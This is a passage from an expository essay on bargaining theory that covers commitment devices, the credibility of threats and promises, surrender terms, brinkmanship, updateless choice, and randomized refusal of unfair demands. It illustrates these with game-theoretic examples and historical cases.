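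The target of a threat can use the same method. Schelling describes police officers who, before they speak to a driver, write the car's licence number on a numbered ticket that nobody can erase. After that, the driver gains nothing by threatening them.

A side can also hand the decision to someone else. The delegate may have instructions it can't change, as when a government negotiates under a law that the legislature won't be back in time to amend. Or the delegate may have different motives. An insurance company is more likely than a private driver to carry out a threat to sue, because it has other claims to think about. Union leaders sometimes in effect delegate the decision to their members by stirring them up before wage talks, so that the members will strike if the leaders accept too little.

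Reputation can make a threat or promise credible when the side making it will face similar disputes later. A union that deals with many plants can say that giving way at one would weaken its position at all the others, but a firm with one plant and one union can't make that argument. Future opponents have to see both the original demand and the outcome, so the current opponent may insist on secret talks. Reputation adds little credibility to a surrendering side's threat, because a side that expects its enemy to destroy it expects few later disputes in which a reputation would help, whereas a victor with more wars ahead has much more to lose.

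A contract attaches a penalty to breaking one's word, but the parties can often renegotiate it. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the buyer's bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party should accept, because it gets nothing if the house sells at that price. Schelling suggests betting with many people, which makes buying them all off too expensive. With a promise, the beneficiary can hold the contract. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and Schelling explains that it is valuable because nobody lends money to a borrower they can't take to court. Two countries at war usually have no court that could enforce their promises to each other in this way.

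Finally, an agent can change itself. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, notes that a defender can delegate retaliation to vengeful people, to automatic machines, or to the defender's own future self. A person might undergo re-education in the hope of becoming willing to retaliate. A software agent might be able to edit its decision rule directly. Either one still has to convince its opponent that the change is real, which is easier for programs that can verify each other.

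All of these methods work better with clear conditions. If W threatens to respond to "serious" violations, S can break the terms a little and expect W to find an excuse for doing nothing, because by then both sides would prefer to avoid a fight. Schelling therefore recommends tying threats to visible acts and, where possible, dividing a large threat into small ones. For example, a donor is hard to believe if it threatens to end all aid over any misuse by a government, but it can show that it is serious, at little loss to itself, by cutting aid slightly after each small misuse. Threateners can also leave it partly to chance whether disaster happens, so that they never have to choose it deliberately.

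### When the other side can't see the commitment clearly

In the cases so far, the other side has seen every commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight errors in observing the first mover's choice could eliminate the advantage of moving first.

The same reasoning applies to the harbour game. Suppose the weaker side can install charges that will destroy the harbour automatically if the town falls. Installing them lowers its payoff by 0.1. If the stronger side can see the charges, it leaves the town alone, and the weaker side gets 3.9 instead of 1.

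Now suppose the stronger side's spies are wrong 1% of the time. If the stronger side were certain that its opponent always installs charges, it would dismiss any report of an empty harbour as a mistake and always leave the town alone. But then the weaker side could save 0.1 by not installing any. The stronger side would expect this, so it couldn't be certain of the charges. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomises, the weaker side installs no charges and the stronger side takes the town whatever its spies report.

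Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They showed that the game he analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the original one when errors are rare. In the harbour game, the weaker side installs charges 99% of the time. The stronger side leaves the town alone whenever its spies report charges, and about 97% of the time when they report none. Because charges are so common, a report of none is as likely to be wrong as right, and the stronger side then expects a payoff of 2 whether it attacks or not. The weaker side gets about 3.9 on average, almost as much as it would get if its opponent saw perfectly.

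Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in games with any number of players, slight noise in observing commitments almost always leaves at least one of the original subgame perfect outcomes approximately intact. Chicken is also less vulnerable to noise than the harbour game. A driver who expects the other to swerve wants to dare anyway, so noise gives that driver no reason to skip the commitment. But noise does allow the opposite equilibrium, where the second driver dares regardless and the first swerves.

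An experiment by Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, supported van Damme and Hurkens. Students played a game in which a leader who successfully committed would earn 4.80 German marks instead of 3.20. When the follower's information was wrong 1% of the time, 13 of 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. When it was wrong 10% of the time, only 7 of 20 committed in the first round, but 14 did in the fifth. But the players knew the exact error rate and had several rounds to learn. Two countries approaching a single war have neither advantage, and the first-round results suggest that noise could matter more for them.

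Having to pay for information causes a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that, in many standard games, if observing the leader has even a small cost, payoffs are the same as if nobody could observe it. A follower that is sure what the leader will do won't pay to observe it, so the leader has no reason to commit. Commitment becomes valuable again if the players sometimes make mistakes. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) found that commitment can also keep its full value when followers can choose how precise their information is, at a cost, again in an equilibrium where players randomise.

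### The victor's promise

Suppose S believes W's threat and offers to let W keep 15 units if W disarms. S would have 85 units, and each side would be 10 units better off than in a war.

Once W has disarmed, however, S could take everything with almost no risk or loss. S's conflict payoff rises to nearly 100 and W's falls to nearly 0, so S would gain almost 15 by breaking the agreement. W can foresee this, so it expects almost nothing if it surrenders and 5 if it fights. It fights, and S gets 75. That is 10 less than S would get under the agreement, and S loses it because it can't make W believe that it would keep its promise.

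Leventoğlu and Slantchev discuss the same problem for a side whose power is about to grow anyway, whereas here the agreement itself makes S stronger. The problem doesn't always prevent a settlement. By their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory, with both sides still able to fight, so the losers kept some means of enforcing the terms.

A loser might also worry that agreeing to terms will make it look weak and invite harsher ones. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, found that this need not happen, even when the side making the offer can withdraw it after the other accepts. Suppose S doesn't know whether war would cost W 5 units or 9. W would accept no less than 5 units in the first case, but as little as 1 in the second. If S thinks the higher cost is likely enough (above about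 83% with these numbers), it offers 1 and risks a war. If W accepts, S learns that W's costs are high, but it has no reason to change the offer because 1 unit is already the least W would take.

The result assumes that military strength stays fixed. W can safely reveal that it would accept a low offer, but handing over its weapons still changes what S can do to it.

### Protecting a loser that has disarmed

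The simplest remedy is for W to keep some weapons. S has no reason to attack as long as its conflict payoff is no higher than what it gets under the agreement. If W keeps 15 units, S gets 85, so W can give up weapons until S's conflict payoff reaches 85. For example, S's chance of victory could rise from 0.9 to 0.95 and its war costs could fall from 15 to 10, which would give it a conflict payoff of 95 − 10 = 85. If W disarms any further, S will do better by attacking.

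At that point, S can't credibly demand more land by threatening to attack, since an attack would gain it nothing. But S could quietly seize a single unit. W's conflict payoff is now 5 − 5 = 0, so it would rather accept 14 units than fight over one. S could then seize another. W needs a smaller form of retaliation that it would actually use, which is one reason for Schelling's advice about dividing up threats.

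The risk is greater if the land is a source of military strength. In later work on bargaining over such things, Fearon finds that one concession leads to another. If small changes in resources greatly change the military odds, the weaker side eventually loses nearly everything. If the effects are smaller, the concessions stop at a stable division. A loser should therefore seek terms that let it keep whatever is most useful for defence, even if other land is worth more.

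Another remedy is to disarm in stages. Schelling describes two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second would be tempted to cheat. If they take turns making many small payments, neither risks more than one small payment at a time. W could likewise surrender its weapons a few at a time, and stop if S broke the terms.

Staged disarmament works best if S also gives something up at each stage, such as part of its own army. If S only has to leave W alone, it can comply until W has given up its last important weapons and then attack. W will foresee this and stop disarming while S's conflict payoff is still no higher than 85. W therefore keeps some of its weapons, although the early stages may still show that S can follow an agreement.

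S could instead give W a hostage, meaning anything worth more than 15 units to S that S would lose by breaking its word. W must be able to harm the hostage even after disarming, and S must trust W not to harm it while S behaves. Schelling's gunman might need to take one of the twenty men with him, because the others can't otherwise make a credible promise not to testify. The other nineteen then have to keep one another silent to protect him. Schelling also imagines a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner but fears being reported. The prisoner could confess to a serious crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper has a secret to reveal if the prisoner reports him.

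A guarantor is a third party that will punish S for breaking the agreement. Schelling quotes a nineteenth-century account of the Bhats, revered bards in western India who guaranteed agreements between chiefs. If a chief broke his word, a Bhat would threaten to wound or kill himself, or to kill his own child. The disgrace of causing this was usually enough to make the chief comply. The threat was credible because the standing of the whole caste depended on carrying it out. An ordinary guarantor also needs a motive to carry out its threat. If punishing S would harm the guarantor and the guarantor has little at stake, S may doubt the threat as much as W doubts S's promise to keep the agreement.

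S's reputation might be enough to make its promise credible. Suppose S expects to face more opponents like W, and each will fight rather than surrender if it sees S break its word. S gets 75 units from a fight instead of 85 from a surrender, so it loses 10 units with each of these opponents. Cheating W gains S 15 units once, so S does better by keeping its word if it expects at least two later opponents and cares about the future as much as the present. S has no such incentive if W is its last opponent.

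France had little of this protection when it surrendered in 1940. No guarantor could force Germany to keep the terms, and the fleet France had kept didn't deter Germany from breaking them. In 1942, French crews scuttled much of that fleet at Toulon, which kept the ships out of German hands but did not restore the terms.

### Carrying out a threat that has failed

The loser's threat raises a different problem, because carrying it out may not be rational. Suppose W can do 15 units of extra damage to S but would lose 5 itself by doing so. If S believes the threat, W can expect about 20 units in a settlement, the middle of the new bargaining range, instead of 15. But if S attacks anyway, carrying out the threat would leave W with 0 instead of 5.

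Philosophers argued about this in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with nuclear war in mind. Kavka describes a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its enemy would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the world afterwards. But it would also kill many millions of innocent people, which Kavka treats as a conclusive reason against it. His argument about such cases runs as follows:

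1. If the attack happened, retaliating would be wrong.
2. Intending to retaliate is probably necessary to prevent the attack, and would very likely succeed.
3. The attack would do at least roughly as much harm as the retaliation, so forming the intention has much better expected results than not forming it.
4. When this much is at stake, and serious injustice would otherwise follow, one should do what has the best expected results, provided that the risk of doing something inherently evil is small.
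5. It is therefore right to form the intention to do something that would be wrong.

The conclusion contradicts the common belief that it is wrong to intend a wrong act. Kavka's explanation is that an intention usually matters because it leads to the act, but one meant to deter matters because of its effect on someone else, and if it succeeds, the act never happens.

A second paradox is that someone who is both rational and good can't intend to retaliate, however useful the intention would be, though a vengeful person can. A rational person's intentions fit their reasons for acting, and a good person treats conclusive moral reasons as conclusive. Someone who is both can't form the intention just by saying "I will do it", because they know they would have decisive reasons not to.

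Kavka's third paradox is that good people may then have a duty to make themselves worse by trying to become people who would retaliate. One objection is that the attempt would probably fail, so bluffing would be better. Kavka answers that they can try to change, and bluff if that fails. People who reject the fourth premise can avoid these conclusions. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to corrupt oneself, or to intend a wrong act, will accept the attack instead.

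W's problem has the same structure even if nobody cares about morality. David Lewis's *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) distinguishes the moral paradox from one about rationality, in which forming an intention serves an agent's ends but acting on it wouldn't.

David Gauthier tried to remove the paradox about rationality. As MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out his argument, it has three steps:

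1. It is rational to form an intention if forming it has the best expected results for the agent.
2. If it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to do what one intended.
3. Some intentions, including some threats, have the best expected results even though carrying them out would not. It is therefore sometimes rational to do what is worse for oneself.

On this view, W should carry out its threat after S attacks, because W adopted the best plan available and acting on a plan is part of having adopted it. The threat is a good plan only if it is likely to work. If W would otherwise settle for 15 units, a threat that gets W 20 units when it succeeds and 0 when it fails is worth making if it fails less than 25% of the time.

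Lewis accepts the first step but rejects the second. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be rational and the other irrational. W might be right to make itself into an agent that would retaliate, and would still be irrational when it retaliated. Gauthier thinks it inconsistent to accept a policy and reject the acts it requires, but Lewis sees no inconsistency because he judges the policy and the acts separately.

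Lewis considers another argument for Gauthier's side. To form a real intention, you have to create a desire that would move you to act on it, and once you have that desire, acting on it is rational. Lewis replies that the act is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies the new desire but doesn't serve your desires as a whole.

Lewis's position is more convincing for an agent that has changed itself. A country may be wise to build an automatic retaliation system, but this doesn't make the retaliation a good idea after deterrence has failed. Gauthier's position matters more for an agent that can still abandon its plan. If W accepts Gauthier's reasoning, it may not need a machine or a vengeful general, because its plan alone gives it a reason to act. If W accepts Lewis's, it needs something else to stop it from changing its mind, and S will want to know what that is.

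Lewis thought the paradox had nothing to do with actual American nuclear policy. A country can often deter an attack without a firm intention to retaliate, for example by leaving its enemy unsure what would happen.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) builds on Gauthier's earlier papers but sometimes departs from them. According to MacIntosh (2013), the revised theory holds that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it, or to form an intention one can't expect to be rational to act on. By this test, S's promise in a conditional surrender is rational to keep, because S gets 85 instead of the 75 it would have had without promising. W should not carry out a failed threat, and should not have made it, since carrying it out leaves W with 0 instead of 5.

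### Parfit's hitchhiker and updateless choice

Derek Parfit described a case much like S's promise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone whose car has broken down in the desert offers a passing driver a reward for a ride home, but can pay only on arrival. At each moment, the stranded person does whatever is best for themselves from then on, and they can't lie convincingly. Paying after they get home would be a pure loss, so they know they won't do it. The driver can tell they won't pay, and leaves them in the desert. Decision theorists now call this case Parfit's hitchhiker.

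A hitchhiker who would pay after being rescued gets home, but it is hard to explain why anyone should pay once they are safe. One answer is updateless choice, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it had its present information. Before the rescue, paying afterward looks better than never being rescued, so an updateless hitchhiker pays even when the danger has passed.

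S's position is similar. If W can predict what S will do, S gets 85 from a policy of keeping the terms and 75 from a policy of breaking them. An updateless S therefore keeps its word after W disarms, even without a hostage or a guarantor. If W can't tell which policy S has, a policy of breaking the terms may look better in advance, because W might surrender anyway and leave S with 100.

Updateless choice can also favour carrying out a failed threat. An updateless agent judges a policy by how well it does across all the ways things might have gone, including the cases where S would have given way. If W's threat was worth making because it had less than a 25% chance of failing, an updateless W does the threatened damage even after S has attacked. Gauthier's revised theory, by contrast, recommends keeping the promise but not carrying out the threat.

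Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems, objects that ordinary agents can get the same benefit by committing. If the hitchhiker can sign an enforceable contract in the desert, signing is the best choice at the time, so an ordinary agent will sign. S can likewise bind itself before W disarms. The hitchhiker's trouble then comes from being unable to commit, and doesn't show that paying without having committed is rational.

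The objection is strongest when an agent can see the problem coming and has an easy, visible way to bind itself. Neither condition holds in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, where an ordinary agent stays stranded in the desert and a recognisably updateless one gets a ride. The two kinds of agent also differ when someone predicts their behaviour before they can commit. An ordinary agent that learns of the prediction only afterwards can no longer influence it by committing, but an updateless agent may still act on the policy it would have wanted the predictor to foresee.

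## When risking conflict is rational

A side that prefers many possible settlements to war can still be rational in doing something that makes war more likely. It may hold out for better terms, hoping that the other side gives way. It may make a low offer because it doesn't know how little the other side would accept. It may put both sides in danger to make a threat believable. It may refuse some unfair demands, so that nobody gains on average by making them. In simple cases, one can calculate how much risk is worth taking.

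### Holding out for better terms

Suppose W and S have reached a deadlock in the territory example. W asks to keep 22 units, and S offers W 12. If W holds out, it gets 22 when S gives way, but only 5 when S holds out too and they fight. Let q be the probability that S holds out. By holding out, W expects to get 22(1 − q) + 5q, or 22 − 17q, which is more than 12 as long as q is below 10/17, or about 59%.

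That limit is W's critical risk, the largest chance of conflict that it would accept rather than give way. In general:

critical risk = (own demand − other side's offer) / (own demand − conflict payoff)

S demands 88 units, would get 78 under W's proposal, and would get 75 in a conflict. Its critical risk is therefore 10/13, or about 77%. Each side would lose 10 units by giving way, but a conflict would leave S only 13 units short of its demand and W 17 units short.

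The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that the side with the lower critical risk should make the next concession. Here that is W. It doesn't have to accept 12, because it only needs to concede enough to make S's critical risk the lower one. The talks might go like this:

| W asks to keep | S offers W | W's critical risk | S's critical risk | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
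| 22 | 12 | 59% | 77% | W |
| 17 | 12 | 42% | 38% | S |
| 17 | 14 | 25% | 27% | W |
| 15 | 14 | 10% | 9% | S |

S then offers 15, and they agree. This is also Nash's solution, and in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1956) explained why the two theories give the same result. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over conflict. W's opening proposal would give W a gain of 17 and S a gain of 3, for a product of 51. S's would give W 7 and S 13, for a product of 91. W's critical risk is 1 − 7/17 and S's is 1 − 3/13, so W's is lower exactly when 7 × 13 is greater than 17 × 3. So the side whose proposal has the smaller product always concedes, and keeps conceding until its product is the larger. In the table, the products of successive proposals rise from 51 to 91, 96, 99 and finally 100, the maximum.

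Nash did not describe how negotiators would reach this outcome, which *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) treats as the main drawback of his approach. Zeuthen's concessions are one way they could reach it, and they also show why extreme demands can backfire. If W asked for 24 units instead of 22, its own critical risk would rise from 59% to 63%, but S's would rise from 77% to 92%, because S would have almost nothing to lose by fighting.

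The weak point is the rule about who concedes. Critical risk is the most risk a side would accept, which may have little to do with the risk it actually faces. If W has good reason to think that S is only 40% likely to stand firm, W should hold out, even though S's critical risk is higher. The rule also works only if both sides follow it. If S never moves from 12, W comes down to 17 and waits for S to take its turn, and they end up fighting.

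*Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) derives an even split between identical players without assuming any rule about concessions. The players simultaneously choose how tough to be, and more toughness always makes a breakdown more likely. Each player chooses the point beyond which a larger share would no longer make up for the extra chance of losing everything.

The same calculation applies to someone who receives a threat. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, describes a game in which a victim can resist or comply and a threatener can punish or accept. The threatener only needs to convince the victim that the chance of punishment is higher than the victim's critical risk. In the harbour game, the stronger side gets 4 if it takes the town and the harbour survives, 2 if it leaves the town alone, and 0 if the harbour burns. Its critical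 risk is (4 − 2) / (4 − 0) = 50%, so it should leave the town alone if it thinks the chance of a fire is higher than that.

Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible. Threateners can bind themselves or put up a forfeit, both of which Schelling also discussed. They can also leave the victim unsure what the rational response to resistance would be, or appear irrational, which Ellsberg says Hitler did by actually being irrational. Because all of these methods depend on the victim's estimates, Ellsberg concludes that successful blackmail is an art.

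### Not knowing what the other side would accept

In the autumn of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded a naval base, islands and border territory from Finland to protect Leningrad against a German attack. Soviet negotiators spent months trying to find out how much the Finns would give up. At one point they brought out a map and kept asking whether Finland might part with this or that island, but the Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. Stalin barely reduced his demands, Finland rejected them, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war that followed. Finland gave up more land in the end than the Soviets had originally asked for.

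Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses this case to introduce a model in which a side can rationally take such a risk. Suppose S doesn't know whether fighting would reduce W's payoff by 5 units or not at all. W's conflict payoff is 5 in the first case and 10 in the second. Assume that W accepts any offer at least as good as fighting.

S can play safe by offering 10, which W accepts whether war would cost it 5 units or nothing, leaving S with 90. S can also take a risk and offer 5. W accepts this if war would cost it 5, and S gets 95. If war would cost W nothing, W fights, and the war is worth 75 to S. An offer of 7 would be pointless because W would reject it in the same case as an offer of 5, and S would get less if W accepted. If p is the probability that W's cost is 5, the risky offer is better when 95p + 75(1 − p) is more than 90, which means p is above 75%.

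An S that is 80% sure expects 91 from the risky offer. It accepts a 20% chance of war in order to gain a single unit on average. Sechser's general condition is that a coercer should take the risk when the chance of facing a tough opponent is below

(difference between the opponent's two possible costs) / (coercer's own cost + opponent's higher cost)

which here is 5 / (15 + 5), or 25%.

If war would cost S only 5 units instead of 15, S would make the risky offer whenever it was more than 50% sure that W's cost was 5. Stronger coercers may therefore fail more often, because their lower cost of war makes larger demands worth the risk. Sechser reports that countries with an advantage in nuclear weapons have tended to fail more often when they made threats. This fits the model, but another possible explanation is that opponents didn't believe anyone would use nuclear weapons over the issue in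 dispute. The model also implies that threats should succeed more often against opponents with a reputation for toughness, because coercers demand less from them.

The prospect of later disputes changes what W will accept. Suppose there is a 60% chance that S will later make demands over another territory of the same size. If W accepts a low offer now, S will know that W's cost is 5 and offer it only 5 next time. If W fights, S will conclude that W's cost is 0 and offer it 10. For a W whose cost is 5, fighting is worth 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11, and accepting an offer of x is worth x + 0.6 × 5. This W therefore refuses anything below 8, even though it would accept 5 if this were the only dispute. S could still get it to accept 5 by credibly promising to make no later demands.

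If S could model W perfectly, it would know W's cost and offer 5 or 10 accordingly. W would accept, and there would be no war from this cause. An S that began 80% sure would expect 94 instead of 91. W would gain nothing, because each kind of W would get exactly what it expected from fighting. If S had been only 60% sure, it would have made the safe offer of 10 even without perfect modelling. In that case, perfect modelling would prevent no wars and would only let S reduce its offer from 10 to 5 when W's cost was 5.

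Perfect knowledge of costs also wouldn't remove other causes of war. S might still be unable to promise that it would leave a disarmed W alone. The drivers in Chicken know each other's payoffs exactly but can't work out from them who will swerve.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A side may also create a risk on purpose, because a threat of certain disaster is hard to believe. Schelling imagines a driver whose passenger pulls out a gun. The driver could threaten to kill them both in a crash unless the passenger throws the gun out of the window, but the passenger would probably not believe it. So the driver presses the accelerator to the floor. Both are now in danger without the driver having to choose to crash, and the passenger can end the danger by getting rid of the gun. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty, this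 wouldn't work, because no speed would carry a moderate risk.

The threatened risk has to be larger than the target's critical risk. Suppose driver 1 in Chicken would like both drivers to swerve, and threatens to dare with probability r if driver 2 dares. Driver 2 gets 3 by swerving and expects 5 − 14r from daring, so the threat works if r is above 1/7, which is driver 2's critical risk. Schelling writes the critical risk as 1/(1 + X), where X is the ratio of what the target would lose if the threat were carried out to what it would gain by defying the threat successfully. Compared with swerving, driver 2 would lose 12 in a crash and gain 2 by getting away with daring, so X is 6.

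A threat harms the side making it only when it fails, whereas a promise has to be kept when it succeeds. If a threat were sure to work, making it much larger than necessary would do no harm. But it may fail because the other side doesn't hear it, has already committed itself, or wants different things from what the threatener supposed. In the version of the harbour game where burning the harbour leaves the weaker side with −10, a threat to burn it for certain is worth making only if the chance of failure is below about 21%. The stronger side's critical risk is 50%, so a threat to burn the harbour with a probability just above 50% should deter it equally well, and this smaller threat is worth making if the chance of failure is below about 35%.

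That comparison assumes that the smaller threat is no more likely to fail. Schelling points out that this is reasonable if the danger is a breakdown in communication, but not if some opponents are harder to deter than others. He also favors keeping threats small because they can be carried out by accident. A gun may fire before a robbery victim has time to hand over the money, and a dog that bites trespassers may bite some visitors too.

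A threat that depends on chance is credible only if the danger comes from something the threatening side can't stop at the last moment, such as a speeding car or soldiers who might start shooting without orders. Tossing a coin is not enough by itself, because if it comes up "burn", the weaker side will still prefer not to burn the harbour.

This idea became central to theories of nuclear crises. If two countries can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately. But either can raise the risk of one. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, models a crisis in which the danger grows while both countries stay in it. Each decides when to quit, and the crisis ends when one of them does or when events get out of control.

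In Powell's model, a country's resolve is the largest risk of disaster it would accept if it were otherwise sure to prevail. The formula has the same form as the one for critical risk. A driver in Chicken gets 5 by prevailing, 1 by giving way and −9 in a crash, so the driver's resolve is (5 − 1) / (5 + 9), or about 29%. This is higher than the 1/7 in Schelling's threat because the driver's alternative here is to give way alone, rather than for both drivers to swerve.

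If both countries know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis, because the less resolute one knows the other would outlast it and gives way before there is any danger. Crises happen only when each country thinks it might be the more resolute one. Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays the second-highest bid, except that the countries bid risk instead of money.

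Countries should usually give up well before they reach their limit, because holding on a little longer doesn't guarantee that the other side will quit. In one of Powell's examples, each country thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A country whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%.

Protection against a disaster can make the disaster more likely. If one driver's payoff in a crash rose from −9 to −5, that driver's resolve would rise from 29% to 40%. Powell argues that an American missile defence would make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely unless the defence was extremely good, because the United States would push harder in crises.

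Some scholars have rejected this account of crises because real leaders are very reluctant to take such risks. Powell replies that leaders in the model are reluctant too, but may be even more reluctant to back down. He notes that this fits the historian Marc Trachtenberg's findings on the Cuban missile crisis. American officials thought nuclear war could come without anyone deciding to start it, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to influence the Soviet Union. Accidents created a similar shared risk in Payne's simulation, although its rules gave a losing leader little reason to back down.

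A threatener can also use small risks repeatedly. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) considers an aggressor that demands regular payments but would lose from a war. Suppose it wants 2 units a year, and a war would leave it 10 units a year worse off. If it can threaten only all-out war, it will never carry out the threat, so the victim pays nothing.

Now suppose the aggressor can take a provocative step that leads to war 10% of the time. If the victim stops paying and the aggressor does nothing, the victim will conclude that it never needs to pay again. If the aggressor takes the step and the payments then resume, it can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 units a year, which is better than nothing. So the victim can believe the aggressor would take the step, and it pays if war would be bad enough for it. This equilibrium depends on what the two sides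 expect of each other, and it isn't the only one. In others, the aggressor routinely takes the risky step every few years, which may eventually lead to war.

Schwarz and Sonin's example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who had copies of Louis XV's secret plans for invading Britain. D'Eon threatened to publish them unless the king granted money and permission to stay in England. Publishing everything would have made d'Eon a hated traitor, so the French court didn't take the threat seriously at first. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few scraps of the letters and vague hints about the rest. Each hint risked alerting the British to the documents, and the king gave in. A losing side in a war could similarly make limited use of weapons that it would be foolish to use all at once.

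The risk of escalation can also discourage the side that relies on it for deterrence. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a defender deciding whether to fight a conventional war that might turn nuclear by accident. This risk makes the challenger less willing to attack, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight back. If the challenger doubts that the defender would fight, the defender may need a larger conventional army to deter an attack when the nuclear risk is greater.

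Theorists disagree about whether such risks make countries more restrained. In a later model by Powell (2015), a challenger can improve its military position only by accepting more risk, and it uses less force when the defender is likely to have more resolve. In Schram's model, the risk grows with the length of the war, so overwhelming force can be the safer choice. Schram thinks this may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly. Which model applies depends on whether the risk comes mainly from the amount of force used or from the length of the war.

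### Refusing some of the time

A side can also use the risk of conflict to defend itself against an opponent that has committed to an unfair demand. Giving in may be the best response once the commitment exists, but always giving in rewards opponents for making such commitments. Never giving in removes that reward, but leads to disaster whenever an opponent commits anyway. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested refusing just often enough that the opponent can't expect to gain from the demand, and Mikhail Samin has applied this idea to threats and commitments.

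Yudkowsky's example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide, say, $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to offer $5. If the proposer offers only $1, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. The responder still gets something from most unfair offers, which it wouldn't if it rejected everything below $5.

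In Chicken, suppose driver 2 has committed to daring and driver 1 swerves 85% of the time. Driver 2 expects 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 9 = 2.9, which is less than the 3 that each would get if both swerved. For daring to be worse than mutual swerving, driver 1 has to refuse to swerve more than 1/7 of the time, the same minimum as in Schelling's threat. If driver 2 dares anyway, driver 1 expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5, which is 1.5 less than the payoff of 1 from always swerving.

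Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how many opponents will respond to the driver's policy. Suppose a share u of them will dare no matter what, while the rest will dare only if they expect to benefit. A driver who always swerves gets 1 from everyone. One who refuses to swerve 15% of the time gets 3 from the opponents who respond and −0.5 from the others, an average of 3 − 3.5u, which is better than 1 if u is below about 57%. A driver who always refuses gets 3 − 12u, which is better than 1 only if u is below about 17%. Refusing occasionally is therefore much safer than always refusing when some opponents can't be deterred.

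Samin argues that one should treat an opponent that can't respond like any other, even if it is a stone with a threat written on it. If driver 1 gave way to opponents that couldn't respond, others would have a reason to make themselves unable to respond. This is a good argument when opponents chose to become stubborn because they expected it to work, but it is weaker when nobody chose anything. If driver 2 has fainted at the wheel, refusing to swerve deters nobody, and driver 1 should swerve if there is no doubt about what has happened. But a driver who wants to get past may then pretend to faint.

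The policy also has to be believable. Once driver 2 has committed, driver 1 would do better to swerve for certain, so driver 1 needs a binding commitment, a reputation to protect, or the habit of updateless choice. Driver 1's random choice has to be unpredictable. If driver 2 could foresee it, driver 2 could dare in the 85% of cases where driver 1 was going to swerve and swerve in the rest, averaging 4.4. Driver 1 also has to know roughly what driver 2 wants. If a crash were worth −5 to driver 2 instead of −9, driver 2 would average 3.5 from daring against a 15% chance of refusal, and driver 1 would have to refuse more than 20% of the time to make daring unprofitable.

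A harder problem arises when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. In the territory example, suppose W thinks it should keep 15 units, which would leave S with 10 more than it expects from war. To stop S from gaining by offering less, W has to accept lower offers slightly less often than this:

| S offers W | S's gain over war if W accepts | W accepts at most | Chance of war at least |
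|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11 | 91% | 9% |
| 12 | 13 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 15 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 20 | 50% | 50% |

If S sincerely believes that 12 is fair, a disagreement over 3 units leads to war nearly a quarter of the time and destroys about 4.6 units on average. This is much better than the war every time that would result if W rejected everything below 15, but it is still a large loss when neither side is trying to exploit the other.

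S could avoid the loss by offering 15, which gets it 85 units for certain instead of slightly less than 85 on average. But if S always did this, W would gain by raising its idea of its own fair share. So S has a reason to apply the same policy to W's demands, and the policy doesn't determine whose idea of fairness is right. If W adjusts its idea towards S's after each quarrel, S gains by being stubborn. If neither side adjusts, they will keep fighting occasional wars over the same disagreement.

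The policy works best against very greedy demands. Suppose W commits to fighting unless it keeps 24 units, and S would lose only 1 unit by refusing. If S thinks 15 is fair for W, it can agree slightly less than 53% of the time, so that W expects less than 15 from its commitment. S then loses only about half a unit on average through its refusals. A side that commits first may therefore do better by demanding less than the most its opponent could accept, although this doesn't settle what happens if both sides race to commit.

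### How the value of winning more affects the risk

All these calculations use utilities, so they depend on how much an agent values an additional unit when it already has many. The machine in aphyer's comment on *The Demiurge's Older Brother* preferred a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half. Its utility is linear, meaning that every part of the universe is worth the same to it. If the whole is worth 1, half is worth 0.5 and the gamble is worth 0.50001. The same machine would prefer a guaranteed 51% of the universe to the gamble.

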